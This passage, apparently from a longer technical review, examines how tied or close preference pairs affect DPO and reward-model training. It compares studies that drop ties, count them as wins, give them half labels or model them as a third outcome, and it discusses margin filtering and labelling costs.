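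In summarization, the tie-aware losses did better than clear-only training when the model stayed close to its starting point. At a KL divergence of about 10, the Davidson model won 67.2% of comparisons and the clear-only model 63.7%, a difference of nine summaries out of 256. The Davidson and clear-only models both reached 71.5% once they could move further from the starting point. The Rao–Kupper model never got above 68.0%.

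The final version of the paper adds two experiments in which ties arise differently. In one, on Chinese–English translation, Chen and colleagues called two translations tied if different metrics ranked them differently. They report that the tie-aware losses beat clear-only DPO on every metric, using each method's best result over five values of β. Because these ties reflect disagreement between metrics, the two translations may still differ a great deal, for instance if one is more fluent and the other more faithful. Dropping such a pair and treating it as a tie both avoid favoring either translation, but only treating it as a tie trains the model to keep both about as likely as they were.

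The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team sampled eight answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that solves 70.9% of the test problems before preference training. If all eight answers were correct, the team picked two at random to form a tied pair. The tie-aware losses again gave better results, which the team attributes to the models still solving more of the problems they could solve before this training.

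That explanation is plausible because the ties come from easier problems. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, none can be paired with a wrong one, so a developer who drops ties drops the whole problem. Training then covers only problems on which the model sometimes fails, and nothing in the data keeps the model from getting worse at the easier ones. Including tied pairs puts those problems back into the data without labeling one correct solution as better than another. Any other method that keeps the model close to its starting point on easy problems might have the same benefit.

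In all these comparisons, the tie-aware runs differ from the clear-only runs in both data and loss. On a clear pair, the Rao–Kupper loss with θ = 3 is the Bradley–Terry loss with a required margin of 1.10, much like the margin term Meta used for Llama 2. The margin alone could help or hurt. Training with the Rao–Kupper loss on only the clear pairs would isolate the effect of the ties.

*TODO* raises the same difficulty. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on their UltraFeedback sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties. Their loss, which extends the Bradley–Terry model with a tie outcome, did better than DPO on both models. Plain DPO cannot represent ties, so it treated the tied pairs as wins. The result is therefore evidence that modelling ties as a third outcome is better than counting them as wins, but weaker evidence about dropping them. The new loss also did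 well on data without ties, which suggests that part of its advantage comes from the loss itself.

### Keeping only the wide margins

Filtering by reward margin provides a stronger argument for dropping close pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a first reward model on all the pairs, used it to calculate each pair's absolute margin, and trained a second reward model on only the pairs with the largest margins. They used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and three base models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA 3B.

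They report that the filtered data gave better reward models, and that language models trained against those reward models won more comparisons judged by GPT-4. The finding also held for DPO. In their experiments, the gain from cleaner data could match or outweigh the loss from having fewer pairs.

Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that most datasets have a single label per pair. If a share p of people prefer the first response, the ideal loss would weight its win by p and its loss by 1 − p, but the usual loss gives its win the full weight. Writing m for the margin, the difference between the two losses on a pair is

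(1 − p) × m

Lin and colleagues average the square of this difference over the dataset and arrive at

[variance of p + (1 − average p)²] × average of m²

The first factor is smallest when p is high and varies little, so they conclude that pairs with large, consistent margins are best.

But splitting the average into two factors is valid only if p and m are unrelated, and in the Bradley–Terry model the margin determines p. Without the split, the difference is zero for an exact tie, because both losses equal 0.69 at a margin of 0, whatever the label. The difference peaks at 0.28 at a margin of about 1.3, where p is 78%, and falls to 0.07 at a margin of 4. By this measure, ties would be among the safest pairs to include.

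The conclusion is easier to defend using the slope of the loss, which determines how training changes the model. When the scores are already correct, the ideal loss has a slope of zero, but a single win label still pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − p. This force is 0.50 for a tie, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, so a win label is most misleading on a tied pair, which is the assumption behind the filter. But a half label on a tied pair produces no misleading push, so the argument supports correcting the label as much as it supports dropping the pair.

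To check whether small margins go with uncertain preferences, the team sorted 512 training pairs into fifths by margin and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair 12 times. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest margins and on more than half of those in the fifth with the largest. In the fifth with the largest margins, it agreed with the original human label 83% of the time.

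As expected, GPT-4's answers tended to be less consistent on pairs with small margins, but they were consistent on many of those pairs and inconsistent on many with large margins. The filter drops a pair whatever the reason for its small margin, so some of the benefit may come from removing mislabeled pairs that were not close to ties. Also, twelve answers from one model measure that model's consistency, which can differ from how much people agree.

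One measure of success, which Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, can rise even when a reward model ranks no more pairs correctly. It is the accuracy that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the model's own score differences. For example, a model that gives a margin of 1 in every pair and is right 70% of the time gives the chosen response an average probability of 59%. If all its margins double, that average rises to 65%, although the model still ranks the same pairs correctly. Training on wide pairs tends to produce wide margins, so calibrated accuracy would probably rise even if nothing else improved. The comparisons judged by GPT-4 are better evidence, because they don't depend on the reward model's margins.

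HH-RLHF was also an unusual dataset for studying ties, because Anthropic had already removed the weakest preferences. In every pair that the study's filter dropped, annotators had rated one response better by more than the minimum. The study therefore compares dropping close pairs with keeping them as wins, as the translation experiment did, and neither tested half labels.

### What it costs to label a close pair

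Close pairs also need more labels. Lin and colleagues calculate how many people must judge a pair to estimate, within 10 percentage points, what share prefer a given response. At 95% confidence, a pair that splits people evenly needs 97 labels, and one that splits them 90–10 needs 35. Even at 75% confidence, an evenly split pair needs 34. The researchers consider this an unacceptable workload for a whole dataset and recommend choosing better pairs instead.

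The gap is wider if the goal is only to learn which response most people prefer. Three votes give the right majority 97% of the time on a pair that splits 90–10, but a pair that splits 60–40 needs about 65 votes to reach 95%. A developer with a limited budget would do better to collect three labels on each of twenty clear pairs than to collect about 65 on one close pair.

This is a good reason not to buy many labels for one close pair, but a weaker reason to discard a tie that someone has already reported. A reward model doesn't need an accurate p for every pair, because it averages over thousands of them. A labeller with a tie button can also report a tie with one click. By the time a developer knows that a pair is tied, the developer has already paid for the label. Dropping ties therefore saves money on labelling only if the developer can predict which pairs will tie, for example with an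 existing reward model, and send labellers other pairs instead.

Forced choice looks worst on this basis. The labeller has to spend time searching for a difference, and the resulting label is the kind that did harm in the translation and summarization experiments.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once one compares how each study entered its ties, what it held fixed and how it measured success.

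| Study | How ties or close pairs entered | Held fixed | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, plain DPO | As wins | Clear pairs | Translation and summary quality | Slightly worse than dropping |
| Chen and colleagues, tie-aware losses | Third outcome | Clear pairs | Translation and summary quality | Mostly similar to dropping, often at lower KL |
| Lin and colleagues | As wins | Original dataset, then filtered | Scores on test pairs, wins judged by GPT-4 | Worse than dropping |
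| Guo and colleagues | As wins in DPO, third outcome in the new loss | Total pairs | Preference accuracy and general benchmarks | Third outcome better than wins |
| *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* | Half labels | Total pairs | Accuracy and predicted probabilities | Similar accuracy, much lower loss |
| Thornley and colleagues, hotel test | Balanced labels | Clear pairs | Clear pairs with a reversed correlation | Much better than dropping |

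The evidence for dropping ties comes from the two rows that compare leaving close pairs out with counting them as wins. When ties had a label that fits them, the results ranged from no clear difference to a large gain from keeping them. No study in the table found that dropping ties gives clearly better models than using half labels.

The number of pairs also affects how to interpret these results. Chen and colleagues kept all the clear pairs and added ties, as a developer who had already collected both could do. Their translation runs with ties had twice as many pairs, and so twice as many training steps. A lack of data is therefore a less likely explanation for plain DPO's lower scores, but longer training could explain part of the gains from the tie-aware losses. Guo and colleagues held the total at 20,000 pairs, so every tie replaced a clear pair. This is closer to the situation of someone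 deciding which pairs to buy, and it puts ties at a disadvantage because a tie doesn't show what makes a response good.

The hotel test is the most interesting exception because it showed a large benefit with the ordinary DPO loss. Its balanced labels gave neither hotel an advantage on average, whereas the winners picked by BLEURT and the human annotators could share a bias. The tests differed even more, since the large gain on hotels came when the test reversed the correlations, while translation and summarization were tested on texts much like those in training. Those two tests therefore had little chance of showing this kind of benefit.

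The ties in these studies came from automatic metrics, a model's margins, GPT-4's ratings or a formula, not from people. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation and call for tests with human-annotated ties. Such a test would start from comparisons in which several labellers could each report a tie. It would then train models on the same clear pairs, with the ties dropped, given half labels or modelled as a third outcome. β would need to be tuned separately for each version, because ties change how far training moves a model at a given β. Each version would also need several random seeds, because the differences may well be under a point.
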